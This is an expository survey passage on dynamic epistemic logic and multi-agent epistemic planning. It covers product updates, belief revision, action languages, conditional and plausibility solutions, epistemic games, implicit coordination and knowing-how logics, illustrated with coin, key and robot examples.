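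In a product update, an agent's relation links two new worlds if and only if it linked the two old worlds to each other and the two events to each other. Perfect recall is the "only if" half of this rule, and no miracles is the "if" half.

Synchronicity fails if Bill dozes in a room without a clock and cannot tell on waking whether one message arrived or three. He cannot distinguish a history of length one from a history of length three, but in DEL these never belong to the same state, because each update extends every history by one event. A modeller can pad the shorter history with two *skip* events, but only by fixing the maximum number of messages in advance.

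A robot that stores only its latest camera image does not have perfect recall. It sees that the left door is open, turns to the right, and no longer knows whether the left door is open. The product update cannot model this forgetting because it cannot restore a link between worlds that it has removed. The modeller could make the robot uncertain again by pretending that the door may have closed in the meantime, but the robot would then still remember having seen it open.

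The no-miracles property can fail if, for example, Bill can distinguish a red signal from a green one only with his glasses on, and Anne doesn't know whether he is wearing them. With one event for each colour, Bill's relation either links the two events or does not, so he is colour-blind in every world or in none. Splitting each event in two ("red with glasses", "red without glasses" and so on) fixes this but doubles the size of the event model.

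DEL agents thus have a perfect memory and a perfect clock, and they also know every logical consequence of what they know. Burigana and Fabiano list the distribution axiom among the properties of both knowledge and belief: an agent who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. The axiom holds whatever the links are. A DEL agent who knows the rules of chess and the position on the board would also know whether White can force a win. A planner may therefore rely on a helper to draw a conclusion that a real helper would miss.

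### When a false belief meets the truth

In the well-kept birthday surprise, p is true in the actual world, w1, but the daughter considers only w2 possible, where p is false. If someone now announces p in front of everyone, the update removes w2 and leaves her with no possible worlds, as happened to the child who slept through the others' announcement. K_d φ is then true for every φ, because she considers no world possible in which φ is false. She therefore believes both that the parcel has arrived and that it has not.

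No later action can repair this, because the product update only creates links where there were links before. The problem can also mislead a planner. If the goal is for the daughter to believe some unrelated fact q, announcing p counts as a successful plan. The modeller can rule out such plans by adding ¬K_d ⊥ to the goal, which means that she considers at least one world possible. But this still doesn't plausibly describe what she believes after hearing the news, since she would presumably just change her mind about the parcel.

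How a reasonable agent should change its mind is the subject of belief revision theory. Its standard reference point is a list of postulates from 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, known as AGM. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Michael Thielscher and Tran Cao Son adapt these postulates to epistemic states with several agents. They consider what should happen when one agent, a, comes to believe a factual formula φ. Three of their requirements are especially relevant here:

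- **Success.** Afterwards, a believes φ.
- **Consistency.** If φ is consistent, a's beliefs are consistent afterwards, and no other agent's beliefs become inconsistent.
- **Vacuity.** If a did not already believe ¬φ, then a keeps all previous beliefs about the facts, adds φ, and draws the consequences.

Their first operator satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates, but if agent a believed ¬φ, it discards the whole old state. It then starts from a state in which nobody believes anything beyond logical truths, and adds a's belief in φ. For example, if p was common knowledge between a and b, and a now comes to believe ¬p, b also stops believing p despite having heard nothing.

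A second operator, built from an event model, changes less. If a considers φ possible, the operator removes a's links to worlds where φ is false. If a believes ¬φ, it copies the worlds a considers possible and changes the facts in the copies just enough to make φ true. The actual world stays the same, and the other agents believe nothing has happened. For the daughter, this gives a copy of w2 in which the parcel has arrived. This operator also satisfies the adapted AGM postulates, but satisfies some postulates for repeated revision only under extra conditions. One of these requires that if a second piece of news contradicts the first, the result is the same as if the first had never come.

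Thielscher and Son also define a third operator, which always changes the facts and never just removes links. They state that it satisfies every postulate if the classical revision method it relies on is well behaved. But it violates Vacuity if it uses the same minimal changes as their second operator. Suppose a knows only that p and q have the same truth value, and then learns p. Vacuity requires that a then believe q. The operator instead turns the world where both are false into one where p is true and q is false, so a does not believe q.

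Both event-model operators have a further problem that the postulates do not rule out, because the postulates only concern beliefs about facts. In the worlds that agent a newly considers possible, a's own links lead back to a copy of the old state. After the revision, the daughter therefore believes that the parcel has arrived, but she also believes that she believes it has not. KD45 rules this out, since it requires agents to be right about their own beliefs. Thielscher and Son leave postulates for nested beliefs to future work, so their repairs do not yet cover the goals about nested beliefs that set epistemic planning apart.

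An older approach, by Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, adds information to the states instead. In their plausibility models, each agent ranks the worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. We could represent the daughter's false belief by ranking w2 above w1. When the announcement removes w2, w1 becomes her most plausible world and she believes p. The modeller must decide in advance how every agent ranks the worlds, which Thielscher and Son's operators do not require.

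### Probabilities and names

In the coordinated attack, general a considers it possible that the enemy has captured the messenger. The epistemic state is the same whether capture happens half the time or once in a million attempts. *Dynamic Update with Probabilities* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Barteld Kooi, 2009) adds these probabilities. It gives each world a prior probability, each event a probability of occurring in a given kind of world, and each agent a probability of taking one event for another, and the update multiplies the three.

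Suppose the messenger gets through 90% of the time, and general b initially thinks an attack at dawn is as likely as not. If no messenger arrives, the probability of that is 0.1 if a decided to attack and 1 if not. The two cases have weights 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so b now gives the attack a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. In ordinary DEL, b considers both cases possible before and after, so he learns nothing about whether a decided to attack.

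Probabilities do not make planning easier. Aucher and Bolander note that planning with partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard probabilistic model of acting under uncertainty, is already undecidable for a single agent if plans can be any length.

DEL's atoms have no internal structure, so "block A is on block B" and "block C is on block D" are unrelated facts. Stacking one block on another therefore needs a separate event model for each ordered pair of blocks, which makes n² − n models for n blocks, or 90 for ten. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* extends DEL to replace these models with a single schema containing variables. With n objects, a schema with k variables can stand for up to nᵏ models.

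This richer language can also express things that the basic one cannot state directly. Its variables range over agents as well as objects, so "someone knows that something is blocking the door" is a formula. Names can refer to different individuals in different worlds, so the parent can know that the courier has the parcel without knowing who the courier is, and therefore without knowing which person has it.

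### Languages for writing actions down

Even without objects, each possible audience for an announcement requires its own event model. Burigana and Fabiano point out that a private announcement heard by agents i and j is a different action from the same announcement heard by i and k. With one speaker and nine other agents who may each be listening or not, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible audiences and therefore 512 event models. Languages that generate event models from shorter descriptions avoid this repetition, but they differ in which actions they can describe.

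*Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) calls mA*, the language of *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, the most widely accepted comprehensive action language. *E-PDDL* (Fabiano, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) explains a close relative, mA^ρ, with an example in which three agents stand around a locked box with a coin inside. An agent with the key can open the box, look inside, and announce which side is up. In the description of looking, the action determines whether the coin shows tails, the agent who looks observes the result, and anyone facing the box is aware of the action. From this, the planner derives that the agents facing the box know that the agent who looked now knows which side is up, and that the others believe nothing has happened.

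This works because every action has one of three types: it changes facts, senses something or announces something. The restriction excludes some of the actions that make event models interesting. In Anne's sleight of hand with the coin, one of the events Bill considers possible is pure sensing and another changes a fact, so the action has no single type. The three levels of observation also don't cover a child who pretends to sleep and suspects that the others are whispering.

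Fabiano and colleagues' own language, E-PDDL, keeps the three types but adopts the syntax of PDDL, the standard input language of classical planners. Unlike mA^ρ, it has variables, so a modeller can describe looking once for all agents. They designed it so that different planners could read the same problem file. A translator produces input for EFP, which works with epistemic states, and for RP-MEP, which compiles the problem into classical planning and needs a limit on the nesting of beliefs. The two planners do not always solve the same problem, because E-PDDL has an optional field in which the modeller can write an action's effects on beliefs by hand. RP-MEP uses these effects in place of the ones the translator derives, while EFP ignores them.

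EPDDL is a different language from the hyphenated E-PDDL. Burigana and Fabiano (2022) introduced it because existing planners either used languages tailored to particular fragments of DEL or had no language, which made them hard to compare. In the current version, the modeller can define any pattern of events and any number of observer types. Two types are enough for a private announcement, with a condition such as "is not distracted" determining each agent's type, so one description replaces all 512 event models.

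| | mA^ρ | E-PDDL | EPDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | changing facts, sensing, announcing | changing facts, sensing, announcing | any event model |
| Ways of observing | fully, partially, not at all | fully, partially, not at all | defined by the modeller |
| What agents can sense or announce | a single atom | a single atom | any formula of the language |
| Variables | no | yes | yes |

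Burigana and Fabiano show how to convert any ordinary event model into their format and back, so the shorter notation does not exclude any actions. It can express both Anne's sleight of hand and the child's suspicion. The formulas can include common knowledge but not distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members pooled their information.

The update evaluates observer conditions once for the whole state, not separately in each world. Suppose Bill is paying attention, but Anne thinks he may be distracted. Bill meets the condition for a full observer, so the update treats him as one in every world, including those where he is distracted. Anne ends up certain that he noticed the action. To preserve her doubt, the modeller has to write separate events for an attentive and a distracted Bill, as in an ordinary event model.

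## Nondeterministic actions and conditional plans

Anne can toss a coin onto the table in plain view, or she can shake it under a cup and leave it covered. Let p again be "the coin shows heads". Both actions have the same two events, one that makes p true and one that makes it false, and either can happen in any world. *Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) distinguishes the actions by whether Anne's relation connects the two events, which it does if the cup hides the result but not if she can see it. She cannot predict the result of either action while planning, and she will learn it only from the open toss.

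### Who settles which event occurs

The designated events determine what can really happen, while links between events represent what agents can tell apart. When Anne looks at the coin without Bill noticing, the model needs a second event, *skip*, to represent Bill's mistaken view. Only *look* is designated, so it is the only event that can really happen.

If several designated events can happen in the same world, nature chooses among them, as it does in both versions of the coin toss. Bolander points out that a standard planning textbook treats overlapping preconditions differently, with every event whose precondition holds occurring simultaneously, whereas in DEL exactly one event occurs. If the designated events have mutually inconsistent preconditions, as in most sensing actions, nature makes no choice because the actual world determines the event, although the planner doesn't yet know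 which world is actual.

The planner can also choose which event occurs. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* puts all the actions of a planning task into one large event model and defines a plan as a sequence of events from it. This suits proofs that use automata, which process one event at a time, and tasks can be translated between this form and the usual one in linear time. But reading an ordinary nondeterministic action this way would be a mistake, because if the planner could choose the event in a coin toss, Anne would have a one-step plan for getting heads.

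### Applicability and goals

An action is applicable only if every designated world satisfies the precondition of at least one designated event. Suppose the birthday parcel is at one of two post offices, and we model picking it up at the first office as a single event whose precondition is that the parcel is there. The product update would delete the designated world where the parcel is at the second office. Without this rule, the parent would then appear to have a plan that always works. The rule makes the action inapplicable because no event can happen in that world, so the modeller has to add a second event for the failed attempt.

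A goal, like any formula, holds in a state only if it is true at every designated world, so a formula and its negation can both fail to hold. After an open toss, neither p nor ¬p holds, because one designated world has heads and the other has tails. But "Anne knows that p or Anne knows that not p" holds, because she knows the result in both worlds.

### Looking at a hidden coin

Suppose now that the coin lies under the cup and neither Anne nor Bill knows which side is up. Anne is the planner, and her goal is K_A p, which means that the coin shows heads and she knows it. She can look at the coin while Bill watches her. This is the same sensing action as before, and both of its events (heads and tails) are designated. She can also turn the coin over in front of Bill without looking at it. This action has a single event, with the assignment p := ¬p.

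| State | Designated worlds | Does Anne's relation link heads and tails? | Does Bill's? | Where is K_A p true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the look | heads and tails | yes | yes | nowhere |
| After the look | heads and tails | no | yes | at heads |
| After she has seen tails and turned the coin over | heads | no | yes | at heads |

After Anne looks, there are still two designated worlds, because she cannot know in advance what she will see. Bolander calls this plan-time uncertainty. It disappears when she acts, since none of her links joins the two worlds. Before she looks, she has run-time uncertainty, which she would still have while carrying out the plan.

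No fixed sequence of these actions achieves the goal. Looking leaves the coin as it is, and turning it over exchanges heads and tails, so after any sequence one designated world has heads and the other has tails. The plan has to branch after looking, stopping if K_A p is true and turning the coin over otherwise. The errand with two post offices doesn't require branching, because the six-action plan that visits both offices always works. However, a plan that skips the second office when the first one has the parcel sometimes needs only four actions, including the wrapping.

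A conditional plan must branch on what the planner knows. Anne cannot follow the instruction "if the coin shows heads, stop" while the cup covers the coin. Conditional plans can be written as if-then-else programs, whose conditions have the form "the planner knows φ", or as policies, which assign an action to each state. Bolander requires that a policy for Anne choose the same action in any two states she cannot tell apart, and that she always know that the action is applicable.

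A modeller can also put the choice inside an action. Suppose the action "adjust" has one event that turns the coin over, with precondition K_A ¬p, and another that changes nothing, with precondition ¬K_A ¬p. The plan "look, then adjust" then has no branches. In Bolander and Andersen's framework, plans are plain sequences, so any choice has to go into the event models in this way.

If Bill sees Anne look at the coin and then turn it over, he still doesn't know which side is up after the product update. He could guess that she saw tails and wanted heads, but turning the coin over has precondition ⊤, so the update keeps both worlds and Bill's relation still links them. If we change the precondition to K_A ¬p, the update removes the world where Anne saw heads, and Bill then knows that the coin now shows heads.

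### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

To execute a policy, the planner carries out the action it assigns to the current state, nature settles which designated world becomes actual, and the process repeats until the policy assigns no further action. Three kinds of solution differ in what they require of these executions:

- A **weak** solution has at least one execution that ends in a goal state.
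- A **strong** solution has only executions that end in a goal state after finitely many steps.
- A **strong cyclic** solution may have executions that never end, but from every state it can lead to, some continuation reaches the goal.

Suppose Anne's goal is heads and she can only toss the coin openly. Tossing once is a weak solution. Tossing until heads comes up is strong cyclic, because another toss can always succeed, but it isn't strong, because the coin could come up tails every time. Strong cyclic solutions therefore rely on a fairness assumption, namely that if an action is repeated forever, each of its possible outcomes eventually occurs. If Anne can also turn the coin over, tossing it once and turning it over if it shows tails is a strong solution.

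Andersen, Bolander and Jensen worked out weak and strong solutions for a single agent in a 2012 paper, *Conditional Epistemic Planning*. Jensen (2014), in *Epistemic and Doxastic Planning*, includes an extended version of it. They translate each plan and goal into a formula that is true in the initial state exactly when the plan is a solution. For a plan with a single action α and goal φ, the formulas are:

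- strong: α is applicable, and [α]Kφ, meaning that the agent knows φ whichever event occurs;
- weak: α is applicable, and the agent considers a world possible in which some event of α would lead to her knowing φ.

To translate a sequence "α, then π", one translates π first and uses the resulting formula as the goal for α. The result is equivalent to a basic formula about the initial state, as it is for plans that are plain sequences.

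Their example is a thief outside a dark vault who knows that a diamond is on either the left or the right pedestal inside. She wants to be outside with the diamond. A plan to enter, turn on the light, take the diamond from whichever pedestal it is on and leave is a strong solution. If she turns on the light but reaches for the right pedestal wherever the diamond is, the plan is a weak solution. Reaching for the right pedestal in the dark is not even a weak solution, although it might get her the diamond. A weak solution needs an outcome in which the agent knows that the goal holds, and in the model she cannot feel whether her hand is empty, so she would leave without knowing whether she had succeeded.

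### Searching with AND and OR

To find such plans, the 2012 algorithm builds a tree of OR nodes and AND nodes. At an OR node, the agent chooses an applicable action, which leads to an AND node containing the result of the product update. The algorithm splits this result into information cells, which are groups of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Each cell becomes a new OR node, and nature chooses among them.

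A node is solved if the goal holds there. Otherwise, an OR node is solved if at least one of its children is solved. For a strong solution, an AND node is solved only if all its children are. For a weak solution, one solved child is enough. In Anne's case, looking at the hidden coin leads to an AND node with two children. The goal holds at the child with heads, and turning the coin over solves the child with tails, so the root is solved. The algorithm then extracts the plan from the tree and, for each branch, constructs a formula that is true in that branch's cell and false in the others.

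If Anne turns the coin over before looking, the resulting state is bisimilar to the one before it. The algorithm stops expanding a branch whenever this happens. It loses no strong solution, because any plan that works from the repeated state would also have worked from the earlier one. A strong cyclic solution, however, can revisit a state. When Anne tosses tails for the second time, she returns to the state she was in after the first, and her policy is to toss again. A search for such policies therefore has to keep the edge back to the earlier state. It can build the graph of all reachable states and repeatedly discard the states from which the goal cannot be reached, along with any action that might lead to a discarded state.

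With one agent, there are only finitely many information cells up to bisimilarity, so every branch eventually repeats a state and the search terminates. The search can run forever when there are several agents.

A tree can contain the same state on many branches, and Jensen shows that the 2012 algorithm is slower than necessary. Replacing the tree with a graph gives procedures that match the difficulty of the problem. For a single agent, the difficulty of deciding whether a strong solution exists depends on whether the agent always knows all the facts and whether actions can have several outcomes that the agent can tell apart. EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, contains EXPTIME and is contained in 2-EXPTIME.

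| Does the agent always know all the facts? | Can an action have several distinguishable outcomes? | Deciding whether a strong solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | PSPACE-complete |
| yes | yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| no | no | EXPSPACE-complete |
| no | yes | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

If the agent knows all the facts, an information cell is a single world, which takes n bits to store. Otherwise a cell can contain up to 2ⁿ worlds, so the memory needed grows exponentially with n. When the agent can distinguish an action's outcomes, the search for a plan becomes a game against nature. By a classical theorem, games that need polynomial memory are as hard as exponential-time computation, and games that need exponential memory are as hard as doubly exponential-time computation.

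Jensen proves the lower bounds by constructing planning tasks that simulate Turing machines. The PSPACE result assumes that preconditions, postconditions and goals contain no event operators. All four results match the known results for ordinary automated planning, so the richer formalism does not raise the complexity class for a single agent.

### Planning for expected outcomes

A strong solution has to work for every possible outcome, and many everyday goals have no such solution. Andersen and colleagues give the example of someone at the top of a dark staircase who wants to get to the basement unharmed. There is a light switch next to her, and she believes that the bulb works but isn't certain. She would probably trip in the dark, but going down without light is still a weak solution because she might not. If she cannot replace the bulb, there is no strong solution. The sensible plan is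 to flick the switch and then go down, but the standard definitions class it as only a weak solution, the same as going down in the dark.

Andersen and colleagues therefore add a plausibility ranking to both worlds and events. After an action, the agent ranks the new worlds by how plausible their events are, and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties. A strong plausibility solution must reach the goal in all of the most plausible outcomes, and a weak plausibility solution in at least one of them. From strongest to weakest, the kinds of solution are strong, strong plausibility, weak plausibility and weak, and every solution of one kind is also a solution of the next. Flicking the switch and then going down is a strong plausibility solution. Going down in the dark is not even a weak plausibility solution, because she expects to trip.

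Each outcome here is an information cell, a set of worlds the agent can't tell apart, rather than a single world. Suppose a customer pays by debit card and expects the payment to fail because she believes her account is empty. The payment could also fail because the card reader is broken, even if the account has money in it. She considers this case the least plausible, but she couldn't tell the two failures apart. Both therefore belong to the outcome she expects, and her plan for that outcome has to work in both.

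If the light stays off, an agent following the plan "flick the switch, go down" would still walk down a dark staircase. Plausibility plans therefore need an agent who notices unexpected outcomes and replans. If she has a spare bulb, she can switch off the power, replace the bulb, switch the power back on and go down. If the spare is also broken, she can replan again.

If both searches expand nodes in the same order, a search for strong plausibility solutions expands no more nodes than a search for strong solutions. But the plausibility ranking does not reflect how bad an outcome would be, so an unlikely accident that no replanning could recover from counts for as little as an unlikely delay. The framework also covers only a single agent.

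### The generals' message

In the usual model of the coordinated attack, *delivery* is the only designated event when general a sends his message to general b. General a considers *loss* possible, but the planner does not. A plan in this model therefore only has to work when every messenger gets through.

Suppose we also designate *loss* and set the goal K_b d, that b knows of the attack. After the first message there are two designated worlds. b knows d in (w1, *delivery*) but not in (w1, *loss*), because he cannot distinguish the latter from (w2, *loss*), where a has not decided to attack. Sending the message is therefore a weak solution. No strong solution exists, since b doesn't know d at the start and whichever message the generals try first can end in *loss*. There is no strong cyclic solution either. Once the enemy has the only messenger, every later attempt must also end in *loss*,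 and b still considers a world without an attack possible.

If general a had an endless supply of messengers, sending one after another until b knows d would be a strong cyclic solution for a planner who sees everything. General a could not follow this policy on his own, because he can't tell *delivery* from *loss* and so wouldn't know when to stop without an answer from b.

### Games against an opponent

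A strong solution has to work whatever nature does, so we can treat nature as an opponent. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, by Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, divides the events of a single event model between a controller and this opponent, called the environment. The two take turns choosing one of their own events that can happen in the current world. A strategy specifies which event the controller chooses after each possible history. It is winning if the goal formula becomes true at some point whatever the environment does.

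A nondeterministic action becomes two moves in such a game. The controller's event records that someone has tossed the coin, and the environment then chooses between an event for heads and an event for tails. Both players see everything, while the agents whose knowledge the goal describes only observe. If the goal is for the coin to show heads, the controller, unlike Anne, can therefore turn it over exactly when it shows tails, without anyone lifting the cup.

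In another version, the agents themselves are the players. A team of agents tries to reach the goal against the remaining agents, and each team member must make the same choice in any two situations that it cannot tell apart.

| Kind of action | Does a plan exist? | Does the controller have a winning strategy? | Does a team have winning strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
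| Public actions, which may change facts | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Preconditions and postconditions about facts only | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| All actions | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

A public announcement can only remove worlds, so a game never needs more useful moves than there are worlds at the start. An opponent still makes the problem harder. The proof uses logical formulas in which "there is" and "for all" alternate. Each variable has its own world, and the players take turns setting the variables with announcements that keep or remove these worlds. Public actions can also change facts, so a game may last much longer, but the state never grows, so polynomial memory is enough to store it.

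When preconditions and postconditions concern only facts, the states can grow without limit, but the controller's problem is still decidable. This is because a position in the game needs to include only the last event, the current facts and whose turn it is. With m atoms, there are at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ positions for each event, plus the initial worlds. The position can omit what the agents know, because comparing histories event by event determines it. If the goal has modal depth k, an algorithm can solve the problem in (k+1)-fold exponential time.

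For teams, this approach fails with just two members and one opponent. The proof uses a game on a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one bit at a time. In each round, the opponent feeds the machine two bits. One team member sees only the first bit and the other sees only the second, and each then feeds the machine a bit in reply. The team wins if the machine reaches one of a given set of states. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether the team has winning strategies. The problem becomes decidable again if the team members form a hierarchy in which each can distinguish everything the next one can. The automaton game has no such hierarchy, because each member sees a bit that the other doesn't.

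## Plans carried out by agents who see different things

In such a game, the question is only whether a team has winning strategies, not how its members would agree on them. People who share a goal often have no chance to agree on anything, and each may see only part of the situation. Suppose Anne is going away and wants Bob to be able to use her flat. She plans to put the key under the doormat, and Bob will then take it and open the door. Each step is possible and the last one achieves the goal, but nobody has told Bob where the key is. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to define plans in which whoever acts next knows that the plan will work.

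### Perspective shifts

As before, an all-knowing outside observer designates only the actual world, and a single planning agent designates every world it considers possible. When several agents each plan for the whole group, each must consider the others' uncertainty as well as its own, because it can't expect any agent to take a step unless that agent knows the step won't fail.

A perspective shift turns a state s into agent i's view of it, written sⁱ. The shift keeps the worlds, facts and links of s, but changes the designated worlds to those that i considers possible from some designated world of s. A formula φ is true in sⁱ exactly when K_i φ is true in s. Applying a second shift gives nested views. Anne's view of Bob's view, (sᴬ)ᴮ, designates the worlds that we can reach by a link for Anne followed by a link for Bob, and φ is true in it exactly when Anne knows in s that Bob knows φ.

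### The key under the doormat

Let m be "the key is under the mat" and h be "Bob has the key". Anne has put the key there, so m is true in the actual world, w. Bob cannot tell w from a second world, v, where m is false, but Anne can. Bob's action *try-take* has two designated events. *Success* has precondition m, and makes h true and m false. *Failure* has precondition ¬m and changes nothing. Bob will notice which event occurs, but Anne, who is away, will not.

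| Point of view | Designated before *try-take* | Designated after *try-take* | Is h true in the resulting state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | w | (w, *success*) | yes |
| Anne | w | (w, *success*) | yes |
| Bob | w and v | (w, *success*) and (v, *failure*) | no |
| Bob, if Anne has told him about the key | w | (w, *success*) | yes |

For the outside observer, *try-take* is a complete plan. It also makes h common knowledge, because Anne can tell the worlds apart and Bob can tell the events apart, so no link joins (w, *success*) to (v, *failure*). The plan is also complete from Anne's point of view. But Bob has to carry out the action, and as far as he knows it could fail. Anne knows this, so she can't count on him to try.

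A phone call fixes the plan, because announcing m removes v. Bob would also know enough if he had watched Anne hide the key. Adding a step in which Bob looks under the mat does not help, because before he looks, he still considers it possible that there is no key, so he doesn't know that the rest of the plan will work.

To state the test exactly, let ((a))φ mean "action a is applicable, and φ holds after it". An ordinary plan a₁, …, aₙ reaches the goal γ if ((a₁))…((aₙ))γ is true in the initial state. It is an implicitly coordinated plan if the following formula is true there, where K₁ stands for the knowledge of the agent who carries out a₁, and so on:

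K₁((a₁)) K₂((a₂)) … Kₙ((aₙ)) γ

Engesser and colleagues derive this formula from two requirements. The empty plan should count as implicitly coordinated exactly when the goal already holds. For any other plan, whoever acts first must know that the action is applicable and leads to a state where the remaining steps form an implicitly coordinated plan. A planner can check this by shifting to the first agent's view, applying the action, shifting to the next agent's view, and so on. Anne's repaired plan satisfies K_A((announce)) K_B((try-take)) h. She doesn't have to tell Bob to take the key, since he can work that out once he knows where it is.

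Bolander gives an example where the acting agent can't be sure that the action is possible. A cube is in one of two boxes. A robot knows which, and the goal is for a human, who doesn't know, to hold the cube. The action of picking it up from box 1 has a single event, which requires the cube to be there, so the action is not applicable from the human's view. The robot can fetch the cube and hand it over, or say where it is and let the human pick it up. If talking has a lower action cost than moving things, the only optimal plan is the one where the robot says where the cube is.

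### Plans that branch

Whether a sequence of actions passes the test can depend on who is planning. Suppose agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only hand it to agent 2, who can pass it on. Whoever receives the letter reads the address. Agents 2 and 3 know at the start that it is for one of them, but not which. Agent 1 can verify the plan "1 passes the letter to 2, then 2 passes it to 3", but agent 2 can't, because the letter might be for agent 2. Agent 2 can still find a policy in advance: wait for the letter, keep it if the address says 2, and otherwise pass it on.

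An implicitly coordinated policy has to handle every outcome the acting agent considers possible, including ones an outside observer could rule out. Some tasks therefore have a centralised solution but no implicitly coordinated one. But Engesser and colleagues prove that in every non-goal state that such a policy reaches, some agent has an action to take and knows that the policy will succeed from there.

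Engesser and colleagues tested their planner on the Russian cards problem. Alice and Bob each hold three of seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, and Eve holds the last one. Alice and Bob want to learn each other's cards through public announcements without Eve learning who holds any card other than her own. Alice has 0, 1 and 2. To keep the search manageable, they required Alice to start by naming five possible hands, including her own, and Bob to reply by naming Eve's card. This leaves 46,376 possible first announcements. After about two hours, the planner found that Alice should say her hand is 012, 034, 156, 236 or 245. Bob holds at least one card from each of the four false hands, so he can rule them out. Eve can rule out only two hands. Each card she doesn't hold is in at least one of the remaining three hands but not in all of them, so she can't tell who holds it.

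The planner solved letter passing much faster, taking five seconds on average with 50 agents in a random network. In a harder version, the agent holding the letter can check only whether it is addressed to them, so the plan has to branch. The average time for this version rose from 0.02 seconds with 10 agents to 39 seconds with 30.

### When everyone makes their own plan

A shared policy of this kind succeeds if everyone follows it, but agents who plan separately may choose different policies. *Better Eager Than Lazy* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can go wrong even when all the agents see everything. In its simplest example, either of two agents can achieve the goal in one step. Agent 1 plans for agent 2 to do it, and agent 2 plans for agent 1 to do it. Both plans are correct, but neither agent acts, so they are in a deadlock. These agents are lazy, meaning that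 each avoids its own actions unless every successful plan needs them.

A naively eager agent acts whenever it can do so as part of a successful plan. This prevents deadlocks but allows agents to undo each other's work. Suppose a chess piece stands on the middle square of a row of five. Agent 1 can only move it left, agent 2 can only move it right, and the goal is to get it to either end. Each agent tries to move the piece to the end it can reach, so they may move it back and forth forever.

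An optimally eager agent chooses a plan whose longest possible run is as short as possible, and it prefers its own actions only when choosing among equally good plans. If agent 1 moves first, the left end is then one move away and the right end is three moves away, so agent 2 lets agent 1 finish.

Uncertainty makes it harder to say which plan is shortest. Suppose the piece is on square 3, but agent 1 thinks it may be on 4 and agent 2 thinks it may be on 2. For agent 1, going right takes at most two moves and going left may take three. For agent 2 it is the other way round. Each therefore waits for the other to move. Bolander and colleagues solve this by counting each move from the view of the agent who makes it. Either direction may then take three moves, so each agent prefers to move the piece itself.

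| Type of agent | If all agents have the same uncertainty | If their uncertainty differs |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | deadlock possible | deadlock possible |
| Naively eager | no deadlock, but infinite runs possible | no deadlock, but infinite runs possible |
| Optimally eager | every run reaches the goal | no deadlock, but infinite runs possible |

The results for eager agents assume that each agent's policy covers every state that can arise and from which the task is still solvable.

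When agents are uncertain about different things, no type of agent can always prevent infinite runs. Suppose everyone sees the piece, but only agent 1 knows that the left end is a target and only agent 2 knows that the right end is one. Then the only plan agent 1 knows will work is to go left, and the only plan agent 2 knows will work is to go right. Whatever their preferences, they may move the piece back and forth forever. So for any group of two or more agents, some solvable task has runs that fail.

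An action that lets agents communicate can make such tasks solvable. In another example, cells 1, 2 and 3 form a row and cell 4 is below cell 2. Robot S starts on cell 1 and has to get to 3, and robot C starts on 3 and has to get to 2. Only one robot fits on a cell. If both know everything, they need five moves. C steps aside into cell 4, S goes to 3, and C comes back to 2. Now suppose each robot knows its own target, but C knows only that S's target is 3 or 4, and S knows only that C's target is 1 or 2. S has to go first and step aside into cell 4. C goes all the way to cell 1, the only place where it is sure not to block S. S goes to 3 and powers down, which announces that it has arrived, and C moves to 2. This plan takes seven moves.

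People would often need no announcement. If agent 1 moves the chess piece left, agent 2 could guess that there is a target on the left, since the move would otherwise make the task harder. The product update does not draw this conclusion, just as it does not let Bill infer why Anne turned the coin over when he sees her do it. *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots* (Bolander, 2023) notes that implicit coordination assumes only that other agents will act rationally in the future. Reasoning backwards from their past actions, which Bolander calls forward induction, was still work in progress.

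### Knowing how

The formula K_B((try-take))h means that Bob knows a particular action will get him the key. Logics of knowing how have an operator that means a suitable plan exists, without naming the plan. In a logic that Yanjing Wang introduced in 2015, Kh(φ, ψ) means that the agent knows how to achieve ψ given φ. This requires a single sequence of actions that the agent can complete from every state where φ is true, and that always ends in a state where ψ is true. The idea comes from conformant planning, in which the agent observes nothing while acting, so a plan such as *look, then turn the coin over if it shows tails* does not count.

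*Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) proves that deciding whether a formula of this logic is true in at least one model is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. This problem differs from planning, where the initial state and the actions are given and the question is whether they allow a plan.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, extend the idea to groups. A group knows how to achieve φ if it has a strategy, possibly with many steps, and its members would know from their pooled information that the strategy will end with φ true. The group can use three kinds of action:

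- actions that only the whole group can perform, such as two people carrying a couch round a corner;
- actions of its members and subgroups, as when one mathematician can prove a lemma and another can prove the theorem from it;
- independent actions that members or subgroups perform at the same time.

In Engesser and colleagues' framework, every action belongs to one agent, so it has no direct way to represent two people carrying a couch.

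The frameworks also differ in who must know that a plan will work. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a patient has two diseases. Doctor 1 is sure only of the first, and doctor 2 is sure only of the second. The right treatment for each disease depends on whether the patient has the other, so neither doctor alone knows how to cure even the disease they are sure of. The only world both doctors consider possible is the one where the patient has both diseases, so the group knows how to cure the patient. An implicitly coordinated plan would need an extra step in which the doctors exchange their findings, because whoever acts next must know that the action will work.

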